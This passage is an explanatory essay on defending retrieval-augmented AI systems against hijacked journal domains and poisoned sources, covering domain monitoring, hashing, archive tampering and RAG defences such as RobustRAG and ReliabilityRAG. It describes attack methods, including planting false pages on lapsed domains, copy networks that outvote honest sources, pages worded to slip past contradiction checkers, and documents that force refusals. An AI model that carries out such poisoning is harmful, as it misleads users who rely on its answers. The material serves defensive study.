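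*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) describes a system that runs checks of this kind for websites that load scripts from other people's domains. An administrator can write rules that block any domain that was registered too recently or appears on a list of known threats. The rule on registration date applies even to domains the site has already approved. If a script fails a rule, the system blocks it for every visitor and alerts the administrator. So and colleagues suggest first running the system in a mode that reports problems without blocking anything, so that administrators can fix bad rules. The same approach would suit a source list, and the keeper of a journal list could use the Hijacked Journal Checker as the list of threats.

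### How often to check

A takeover that happens at a random time will last, on average, half the interval between checks before the keeper finds it. The harm can be counted in entry-months, where one entry-month is one compromised entry staying on the list for one month:

entry-months per year = takeovers per year × half the interval in months

On average, a takeover goes undetected for half the interval between checks. For a list with two takeovers a year, yearly checks leave 2 × 6 = 12 entry-months of exposure, monthly checks leave 2 × 0.5 = 1, and weekly checks leave about a quarter of an entry-month.

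This assumes that every check works. Suppose one takeover in four leaves no trace the software can detect, perhaps because the buyer got the name at auction and kept the old articles online. With monthly checks, the detectable takeovers would cause 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 entry-months in the first year, and the others would cause 0.5 × 6 = 3. Hourly checks would not reduce the 3, and it would grow each year until somebody noticed the takeovers. Once a keeper has moved from yearly to monthly checks, writing to the owners would probably help more than running the software more often.

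A monthly check can also catch many lapsed domains before anyone else can register them. PyPI, the main public index of Python software, checks the domains of its users' email addresses, since someone who takes over a domain could reset the account's password. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) gives 30 days as the interval, because a lapsed domain will probably still be in its grace or redemption period at the next check. The software runs daily, presumably on a different share of the domains each time. When a domain enters redemption, PyPI stops treating its addresses as verified. It did this to more than 1,800 addresses in the summer of 2025.

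In the earlier example, the *Review*'s domain expires on 1 March and becomes available to strangers on 20 May. A keeper who checks on the first of each month will find it in redemption on 1 May, suspend the entry and still have two weeks to warn the society. If the keeper checks only on 1 January each year, they will find out more than seven months after a stranger could have registered the domain. PyPI accepts that it will miss domains that change hands without expiring, and assumes that both parties to such a transfer are acting legitimately. That assumption is riskier for a journal, because the society may legitimately sell the domain to a firm that drops peer review.

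Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that most domain registrations ended just after a yearly anniversary, with the biggest losses after the first year. A keeper who can check each domain only once a year would therefore catch far more lapses in time by checking about two months after that domain's expiry date than by checking the whole list every January.

The lookups take little effort, but people have to investigate the alarms. If 0.5% of 1,000 entries raise a false alarm each month, the keeper has to investigate 60 false alarms a year to find two real takeovers. At half an hour each, that is 30 hours of work, which a university library could probably manage but a volunteer might not.

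### Why a hash suits a file better than a live page

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's exact contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. The code for the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" starts with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the start to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given code.

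Let *H* be the hash function and, as before, let *x*(*u*, *t*) be what address *u* serves at time *t*. The keeper stores *H*(*x*(*u*, *t*)) on the day of listing, and the retrieval system later accepts the content only if

*H*(*x*(*u*, *t′*)) = *H*(*x*(*u*, *t*)).

A plain pointer list can't guarantee that the content is the same at both times, but this test can. It works no matter who owns the domain by then. If a stranger buys the society's domain and serves anything other than the original listed PDF, the test fails.

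Hashes suit content that should never change, such as a published PDF, a dataset or a closed journal's back issues. On a live page, a new date or a corrected spelling changes the hash as completely as a forged result does. So and colleagues cite an earlier crawl of tens of thousands of domains, in which only 3% of the scripts had fixed content. Articles probably change less often than scripts, but a keeper who hashed the *Review*'s home page would get an alarm with every new issue and soon stop reading them.

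Digital signatures can let the system accept honest updates to a listed journal. The society that publishes the journal would create two linked keys, keep one secret and publish the other. It would sign each new article with the secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the public one. The keeper would store the public key when listing the journal, so the system could accept articles published later. Someone who acquired the journal's domain but not the secret key could not produce a valid signature. The method fails if the society sells the secret key along with the journal or someone steals it, and few keepers could persuade every small journal to sign its articles.

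Keepers can sign their own snapshots. The signature covers the saved page and the date, so anyone who copies the list can confirm that nobody has altered the snapshot since it was signed. The signature doesn't show that the page was accurate when the keeper saved it.

### The May 2025 guidance

The NSA, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and allied agencies recommended several of these measures in their May 2025 guidance, *AI Data Security*. It gives separate advice for what the agencies call curated, collected and crawled datasets.

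The agencies use "curated" to describe large lists of pointers, such as LAION-2B. They advise curators to attach a hash to every item, and users to check it on download and discard anything that doesn't match. They also advise curators to fetch the items again from time to time and either remove any that have changed or flag them for review. Discarding mismatches works for photographs, which rarely need to change. It would remove most of the pages from a list of live journals, so flagging changes is more useful there.

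The example of a "collected" dataset is Wikipedia, which is copied at regular intervals, so someone can time a malicious edit for just before the copying. The agencies suggest copying articles in a random order, or freezing edits long enough to review them before releasing the copy. A random order would defeat the prediction method Carlini and colleagues described, but an edit that survives for weeks would still get in. A freeze helps only if reviewers recognise the bad edit, and the agencies acknowledge that subtle ones can look valid to people.

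Crawled datasets have no approved original to hash, so the agencies recommend relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many different websites. They advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. Agreement is good evidence only if the sites are independent. The Pravda network publishes the same material on about 150 sites, so a simple count would make its false stories look well supported.

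For all three kinds, the NSA and its partners recommend keeping data in a signed, append-only database where feasible. Each change becomes a new entry, so no single person can quietly rewrite the history. A list keeper could store the listed addresses this way. When someone asks an index to change a journal's homepage, the record would show who asked, who approved it and what the old address was. This would help investigators if the new address turned out to belong to a clone of the journal.

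### Suspending an entry and restoring it

An alarm is a reason to recheck an entry, but many alarms will have innocent causes. A journal that joins a large publisher may change its domain, redirects and page design in the same week. Suspending the entry is still the safer first step, since losing a journal for a few days does less harm than citing a forged article from it. If the journal is the only good source on its subject, the system could use the keeper's last approved snapshot in the meantime and show its date.

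The reviewer should contact the owner through the independent contact address on file, read some recent articles and check whether the old issues are still there. The reviewer then has to judge the source and the entry's address separately. Scopus confused the two when a report that someone was impersonating the *Transylvanian Review* led it to review the real journal's quality.

Wikipedia's editors have a procedure for this, set out on Wikipedia's page on usurped domains. For each citation that links to a retaken site:

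1. If an archived copy of the original page exists, the editor links to the copy and marks the live address as usurped.
2. If there is no copy but readers can check the source some other way, as with a printed journal, the editor removes the link and keeps the citation.
3. If the source existed only at that address, the editor removes the whole citation, because nobody can verify it any more.

Wikipedia's usurped mark matters because a bot editing links might otherwise restore the dead address. A list keeper needs a similar mark, or the next automatic import from another index may bring back the bad domain.

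A retrieval system could follow the same steps by answering from a copy made before the takeover, or by keeping the journal's name on the list without an address until the society has a new one. The procedure depends on the archive keeping its pages unaltered, and in February 2026 Wikipedia's editors found that one of their main archives had changed some of its pages.

### The archive.today case

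Archive.today is a website that saves copies of web pages. It is not connected to the Internet Archive, and its operator's identity is not publicly known. According to *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), the English Wikipedia cited it almost 690,000 times.

In January 2026, archive.today began a denial-of-service attack on a small blog, flooding it with traffic to knock it offline. The site's page where visitors prove they are human had a script that used their browsers in the attack. Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February. Many were reluctant to drop archive.today because it held the only surviving copies of many sources.

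On 18 February, editors found evidence that the operator had also changed some saved pages, replacing an alias the operator had used with the name of the blog's owner. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* (2026) reports that the altered pages were copies of another person's blog post, which the blog's owner had mentioned when writing about the attack. Two days later, the editors agreed to deprecate archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually block new ones. More than 200 editors took part. Heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, had said it might step in if the editors could not agree.

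Some editors thought the ban went too far. One argued below the article that a single incident in an unusual personal dispute did not show that the operator tampered with pages in general. Mitchsavl pointed to the site's earlier record, including an unapproved bot that had added links to it across Wikipedia. Replying to another critic, who called the ban censorship, Mitchsavl wrote that someone willing to alter pages and attack a blog over a dispute might also alter large parts of the archive, perhaps automatically. Most of the 690,000 copies are probably accurate, but many had no second copy to compare them with. Editors therefore could not tell which ones to trust, which made the archive of little use for proving what a page used to contain.

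An archive is therefore a trusted source too, and replacing a bad link with an archived copy moves the reader's trust from the site's new owner to the archive's operator. A keeper can reduce that dependence by hashing the archived copy's text on the day of linking. An exact hash works well here because a saved copy should never change, and such a hash would have exposed the altered pages. Saving a second copy in an unrelated archive would also let the keeper recover the original text.

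Honest archives have weaknesses too. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested eight of them, including the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, by having them save pages the researchers controlled. A site could recognise an archive's software from its network details and give it different content from what people saw. Some pages could also carry code that let the site's owner change the saved copy later. All eight archives had at least one of these weaknesses. The new owner of a journal's domain can't use such code to rewrite copies the society made years earlier, unless those copies still load something from the old address, so the greater risk is a site that was already dishonest when the archive saved it.

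Archived copies may also become scarcer. More than 340 American local news sites now limit the Internet Archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted in Techdirt's *wayback machine*, and major publishers have done so for fear that AI companies would take their articles from the archive. A keeper who waits until a domain has lapsed may find no archived copy. Where copyright allows, the keeper can avoid this by saving a private copy when adding the entry.

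### DOIs and the lapse of doi.org

The keeper can also deal with changing addresses by listing something more stable, such as an article's DOI. The server at doi.org looks up the article's current address and redirects the reader there. If the society moves its journal to another domain, it updates the address behind each DOI, and the DOI links keep working.

If a publisher moves an article without updating its DOI, the DOI breaks like an ordinary link. Crossref, which registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, prefers to call such identifiers "persist-able". In its *January 2015 DOI Outage Followup Report* (2015), Crossref borrows a list of five things that must last: the identifier, the content, the link between them, the server that follows the link, and a way to update it.

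On 20 January 2015, the server's address failed because the registration of doi.org had expired. The Corporation for National Research Initiatives (CNRI), an American non-profit, managed the domain for the International DOI Foundation. It had not set the domain to renew automatically, and its staff missed a reminder email. Crossref's *Problems with dx.doi.org on January 20th 2015* (2015) reports that CNRI first blamed a mistaken DNS change and that Crossref wrongly corrected people who had guessed the real cause.

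CNRI renewed the domain within hours, but the correction took about 48 hours to spread through the DNS. For at least part of that time, up to half of all DOI traffic failed. The article records and the lookup system kept working throughout, and links that used other addresses for the same server, such as dx.crossref.org, still worked. Crossref notes that without the registrar's grace period, somebody else could have bought the name as soon as it expired. The new owner could then have controlled where DOI links in millions of papers led.

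Automatic renewal has made a repeat of that mistake unlikely, but the system still depends on other companies. On 18 November 2025, a fault at the network company Cloudflare made many DOI links slow or unusable for about seven hours, according to Pingoru's *Crossref incident* (2025). Precautions can also go wrong. Sporny (2015) describes an outage at w3id.org, another service for permanent addresses, during a move to a new registrar that was made partly to pay for the domain years in advance.

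A DOI is most useful to the keeper of a list as a second record to compare with the list's entry. If the *Review*'s DOIs start leading to a new domain while the list still has the old one, the journal has probably moved, and the society may soon let the old domain expire. The keeper can update the entry before that happens. But if the society forgets to renew the domain and never updates its DOIs, they will redirect readers to the site of the stranger who registers it.

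## What can the retrieval system do when a source may be bad?

Even a careful list keeper will miss some takeovers, so a retrieval system also needs defences that work while a bad source is still on the list. A developer can rank documents partly by their source, use agreement between sources to estimate which are reliable, or limit how much any one document can change the answer.

### Ranking by source

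A system that ranks by source multiplies each document's similarity to the question by the reliability prior of its source:

score = similarity × reliability prior

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this formula in July 2026 on 120 documents about health. The priors, which they set by hand, ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text. Established news got 0.75, users' posts 0.40 and unknown sources 0.35. The researchers wrote ten of the documents to make false medical claims and closely match the test questions, and labelled these documents as users' posts or AI-generated text. For each of ten questions, the software found the 15 most similar documents, applied the priors and kept the top five.

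The number of relevant results rose from 24 to 36 out of 50 (0.48 to 0.72), but the number of planted documents fell only from 16 to 14 (0.32 to 0.28). The planted documents' share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. It can rise because the priors also push down some honest pages, so a false post by a user (0.40) can overtake an honest page of unknown origin (0.35). With so few questions, a change of two results could easily be chance.

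This was also an easy test, because every planted document was labeled unreliable. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon warn that someone could label misleading text as reliable and avoid the penalty entirely. Anyone who takes over a listed journal's domain gets the reliable label automatically. The table shows their priors applied to a false page about peat and floods and to two sound pages that compete with it, using invented similarity scores.

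| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False page on a site labelled AI-generated | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| The same page on a hijacked journal's domain | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Sound article in another journal | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Sound news report | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.675 |

The false page on the hijacked domain outranks both sound pages. The news report matches the question better and would have come first if the system had ignored sources, so a high prior on a hijacked domain can be worse than no prior. With these priors, no news report could outrank the false page, since even a perfect match would score only 0.75.

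Lowering the prior of the affected site works much better than lowering every prior a little to allow for takeovers, which would hardly help. If 2% of listed journals had been taken over, the average prior would be 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.30 ≈ 0.94, barely below the original 0.95. If a new registration date instead raises an alarm and the system lowers that site's prior to 0.35, the level for unknown sources, the false page scores about 0.30 and both sound pages rank above it. The keeper's alarms therefore need to reach the ranking software quickly.

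Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried raising a document's prior when its three nearest neighbours had high priors. This made little difference in their test, but it could raise the priors of forged documents. Under their formula, an AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.9 to each of three peer-reviewed papers would have its prior raised from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.10 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.56.

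### Estimating reliability from agreement

Instead of setting priors by hand, a system can estimate them from how sources perform. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a system called RA-RAG that does this in four steps:

1. The software prepares test questions from the sources' documents, and a language model answers each question separately from each source.
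2. The sources vote on the answer to each question, at first with equal weight.
3. The software estimates a source's reliability as the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out any "I don't know".
4. It turns these estimates into voting weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

With *N* sources, a source whose estimated reliability is *w* gets a weight of *N* × *w* − 1. In one example, six sources receive a question about when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Two say November 2018, one correctly says November 2017, and three have no answer. A simple vote picks 2018. The two wrong sources have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the right one has 0.89, so the weighted vote is:

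- November 2018: (6 × 0.26 − 1) + (6 × 0.32 − 1) = 1.48
- November 2017: 6 × 0.89 − 1 = 4.34

Hwang and colleagues also simulated nine sources, each either 90% or 10% reliable. Simple voting became much less accurate once more than four were unreliable, while RA-RAG remained fairly accurate. On real claims, RA-RAG estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, close to the 0.165 calculated from fact-checkers' verdicts. It was less accurate for a social media account that posts breaking news (0.66 against 0.74), which had fewer other reports to compare with.

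These estimates can go out of date too. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable source might suddenly publish falsehoods after someone hacks its account. Re-estimating reliability may not reveal the problem. Suppose the *Review of Upland Hydrology* matched the consensus on 180 of 200 test questions, for a reliability of 0.90. If the domain's new owner keeps the old articles and forges one, the journal may still match on 179, for a reliability of 0.895.

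Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, avoid relying on a source's past record by scoring the retrieved documents afresh for each question. They assume that credible documents resemble one another. Their software computes embeddings and estimates how far each document is from an imaginary true one. If δᵢⱼ is the squared distance between documents *i* and *j*, document *i*'s squared distance from the truth is

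½(δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ)

where *k* is a third document. The credibility score is 1 divided by this distance. Suppose the squared distance between two sound articles is 2, and each is 6 from a false page. Each sound article is then ½(2 + 6 − 6) = 1 from the truth and scores 1. The false page is ½(6 + 6 − 2) = 5 from the truth and scores 0.2. The system can put these scores in the prompt or use them to adjust how much attention the model gives each document.

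In tests on small, older models, adding the scores to the prompt usually helped. Gemma 7B's accuracy rose from 48.8% to 70.3% on one set of questions but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on another. A more basic problem is that embeddings barely change when a result is forged, so a sound article with one number changed would still look credible. Adila and colleagues tested something similar by replacing the correct answer in some documents with another word of the same kind. As the share of altered documents grew, the software became worse at distinguishing them from genuine ones.

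### When sources copy one another

Copied pages can make a simple majority vote less reliable. If five independent pages answer a yes-or-no question and each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If three of the pages are copies of one original, those three always determine the result, so the majority is right only when the original is right, which is 80% of the time.

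Copies are even more damaging in the *CrEst* formula. Suppose two false pages are identical, so the distance between them is 0, and each is 6 from a sound article. Each false page is then ½(0 + 6 − 6) = 0 from the supposed truth, while the sound article is ½(6 + 6 − 0) = 6 away. The false pages' credibility is 1 divided by 0, which is effectively infinite. The system combines several embedding models to reduce errors, but every model would give identical pages identical embeddings. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, but it's much more likely in a data void, where a propaganda network may have published most of the pages.

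RA-RAG can make the same error worse by repeating the vote. If five of nine sources copy the same false answers to every test question, they win the first vote, so RA-RAG gives each of them a reliability of 1 and a weight of 9 × 1 − 1 = 8. The four honest sources each get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. RA-RAG handled a majority of unreliable sources in the simulation, probably because they did not all give the same wrong answers.

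To count as fully independent, sources would need different owners, text and evidence. Software can merge nearly identical pages into one vote and group sites that share an owner. Shared evidence is harder to detect, because a language model can reword one false claim for 150 sites, and two honest newspapers may rely on the same press release. The system would have to trace a claim back to where it first appeared and give that source one vote, however many pages repeat the claim.

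*GuardRAG* (2026) describes a partial solution. The system retrieves extra documents, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and drops groups that look suspicious. This works poorly against a few bad pages, because they may not form a recognisable group. The system can also drop honest pages that agree, because pages by five hydrologists who separately reached the same conclusion may look much like five pages by one propagandist.

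### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits the influence of every passage without trying to identify the bad ones. In an ordinary system, the model reads all the passages together, so one passage can cause it to disregard the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Until the answers are combined, a false passage can affect only the answer based on it.

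The answers are hard to combine because a model can word the same answer in many ways. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps the keywords that appear in many answers, and asks the model to answer the question from those alone. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads the passages separately.

The guarantee is easiest to follow in a multiple-choice vote. Suppose a system retrieves nine sound passages and one bad one. Six of the sound passages lead to the answer that restored bogs reduce floods, and three to the answer that they have no effect. Whatever the bad passage contains, it can at most make the vote six to four, so it can't change the result. In general, the winning answer is safe if its lead among the sound passages is larger than the number of bad passages. This holds even if the attacker knows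 exactly how the system works.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages per question and a small model, Mistral 7B. With no attack, it answered 71% of short questions about the news correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. They could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions if an attacker added one passage, but the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were bad. Actual attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in some tests of the ordinary system, and 15% of the time or less against RobustRAG. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer.

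The 38% applies to the test questions. The researchers had the correct answers to those questions and assumed that the original passages were sound. A live system has no answer key and no list of sound passages, so it can't show a user that a particular answer is guaranteed.

RobustRAG also gives each passage one vote, so a hijacked journal that supplies three of the ten passages gets three votes. A developer could avoid this by grouping passages by domain and giving each group one vote.

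RobustRAG is also weaker when few passages answer the question. In the short-answer tests, it kept a keyword if it appeared in at least 0.2 × *n* of the *n* answers, with the requirement capped at three. With ten answers, a keyword had to appear in two, so one false page could not get its own keywords through. With five answers or fewer, a keyword had to appear in only one, so a single false page could. This could happen often, because Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) found in *ReliabilityRAG* that only 19% to 31% of the documents retrieved for three sets of questions contained the correct answer word for word. If one page in ten is bad, only two or three of the others may contain the right answer.

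### Finding documents that don't contradict each other

Reducing answers to keywords loses detail, which matters most in long answers. Shen and colleagues' system, ReliabilityRAG, also answers from each document separately, but then uses another model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those documents to the main model in full. If two sets are equally large, it uses the one with higher-ranked documents.

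The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. In the attack tests, the researchers replaced one of the ten with a false page. The short-answer columns show the percentage of 100 questions answered correctly. The biography columns show the scores, out of 100, that another model gave the answers.

| System | Short answers, no attack | Short answers, false page ranked first | Short answers, false page ranked tenth | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, false page ranked first |
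|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 45 | 55 | 81 | 75 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71 | 67 | 68 | 61 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 79 |

With no attack, ReliabilityRAG lost about one point, while RobustRAG lost six on short answers and 20 on biographies. In a separate timing test with Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG took 0.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary system.

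Shen and colleagues also prove that if no more than a fifth of the documents are bad and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance that a bad document gets into the chosen set shrinks quickly as the number of documents grows. When eight out of ten documents are sound, the checker must report false contradictions between sound answers less than about 6% of the time. In simulations with this error rate at 5%, the method could handle about three bad documents out of ten, even when the checker missed a fifth or more of the real contradictions.

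They also tested an attack designed to get past the checker. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, a page that supports "A or B" will rarely seem to contradict the others. When this page ranked first among 50 documents, it got into the chosen set for 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually answered A when several other pages supported it. But this result comes from one attack on one small model. Shen and colleagues also describe an attack they did not test, in which a page leads the model to a sound answer when read alone and a false one when read alongside other documents.

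ReliabilityRAG's preference for highly ranked documents is a bigger problem when a site is hijacked. When there are 50 documents, it repeatedly draws two at random, favouring those near the top of the ranking, and compares the answers that the pairs produce. The first document gets about a tenth of the total weight and the last less than a thousandth. In tests with Mistral 7B, an attack that planted instructions in one page succeeded about 22% of the time when the page ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. When the page ranked first, RobustRAG resisted the attack better than ReliabilityRAG did.

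Shen and colleagues consider the preference reasonable because search engines have spent decades making it hard for spammers to reach the top. A new spam site does face that difficulty, but a stranger who registers the *Review*'s lapsed domain inherits its high ranking.

A later method, described in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), limits how far bad passages can move the combined result. It forms many small combinations of the retrieved passages, computes an embedding for each and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. The method requires most combinations to be free of bad passages. If ten passages are combined in pairs, this condition holds when two passages are bad (28 of 45 pairs are clean) but fails when three are (21 of 45). With a fifth of the passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset, and the attack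 succeeded 1% of the time.

But the guarantee limits only the distance between embeddings, so a forged article with one altered number could stay well within the limit and still produce a wrong answer.

### Which defence for which failure?

| Failure | Ranking by source | Estimating reliability from agreement | Limiting each document's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger registers a journal's lapsed domain | Favours the false page until someone lowers the prior | An old estimate favours it; comparing pages afresh can expose it if others cover the question | Works if enough sound pages answer the question, but less well if the system favours top results |
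| A clone uses a new address | Works if the prior belongs to the address; fails if it belongs to the journal's name | Can expose a false claim but not a plagiarised true one | Works if enough sound pages answer the question |
| An index stores a clone's papers under the real journal's name | Fails, because the papers get the journal's prior | The real journal's good record can hide them | Works if enough sound papers answer the question |
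| Many sites publish the same false story | Works if they have low priors and the search also finds better sources | Fails if copies outnumber sound pages and the system counts each one | Fails once the copies outnumber the sound pages |

Low priors help against a network of unknown sites, and a vote helps against one hijacked journal, so it makes sense to combine them. Suppose each site's vote is weighted by its prior. A hijacked journal, with a weight of 0.95, would lose to a sound journal and a news site, with 0.95 + 0.75 = 1.70. Two sound journals, with 1.90, would outvote five unknown sites, with 5 × 0.35 = 1.75. But a sixth unknown site would bring the network to 2.10, enough to win, so the system would still need to detect copies.

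Voting can't help if the search finds only false pages. In the test by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, the software applied its priors to the 15 most similar documents. If one network had written all 15, no choice of priors could have added a sound page.

### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer when its sources are too few or disagree too much. RobustRAG and RA-RAG already do this at the level of individual passages or sources, where the model can answer "I don't know" and that response is left out of the vote. For the final answer, a developer could require the winning side to lead by at least two independent sources, so that removing any one source would not change the result.

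Tan and colleagues point out that refusing everything would stop attacks but make the system useless, so they judge defences by accuracy as well as by how often attacks succeed. They also cite an attack that exploits refusals, in which one planted document makes a system refuse to answer a particular question. If a flood agency's assistant declined to answer whenever two sources disagreed, the *Review*'s new owner could suppress a correct answer by publishing a false one.

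When sources conflict, it's often better to present both sides. Shen and colleagues suggest that a system could summarise each well-supported view or ask the user to clarify what they want to know. Declining to answer makes more sense when a wrong answer could do serious harm, as with a drug dose, and the user can easily ask an expert.

### Showing readers where an answer came from

For many specialised questions, only one source has the answer. If only the *Review* has measured how a particular valley's bogs affect flooding, the system has nothing to compare with the *Review*'s figures. The system should tell the reader that the answer depends on one source, and show the final address, the date it fetched the page and the date the list's keeper last confirmed who runs the site.

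When there are several sources, the reader also needs to know how many are independent and whether the system left out any that disagreed. Five links look like strong support even if all five pages copied the same press release. If the system shows only the sources that support its answer, the reader can't tell that it rejected a recent article, which might have been a forgery or an important correction.

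Some defences make citing sources harder. The keyword version of RobustRAG writes its final answer without the passages, so it can't directly cite a passage for each sentence. ReliabilityRAG gives the model whole documents, which makes ordinary citations possible.

None of these studies tested whether readers notice such information or change their minds because of it. A flood officer in a hurry may not know what a new domain registration date means. A sentence beside the answer saying that the journal's website may have changed hands would probably be more useful.
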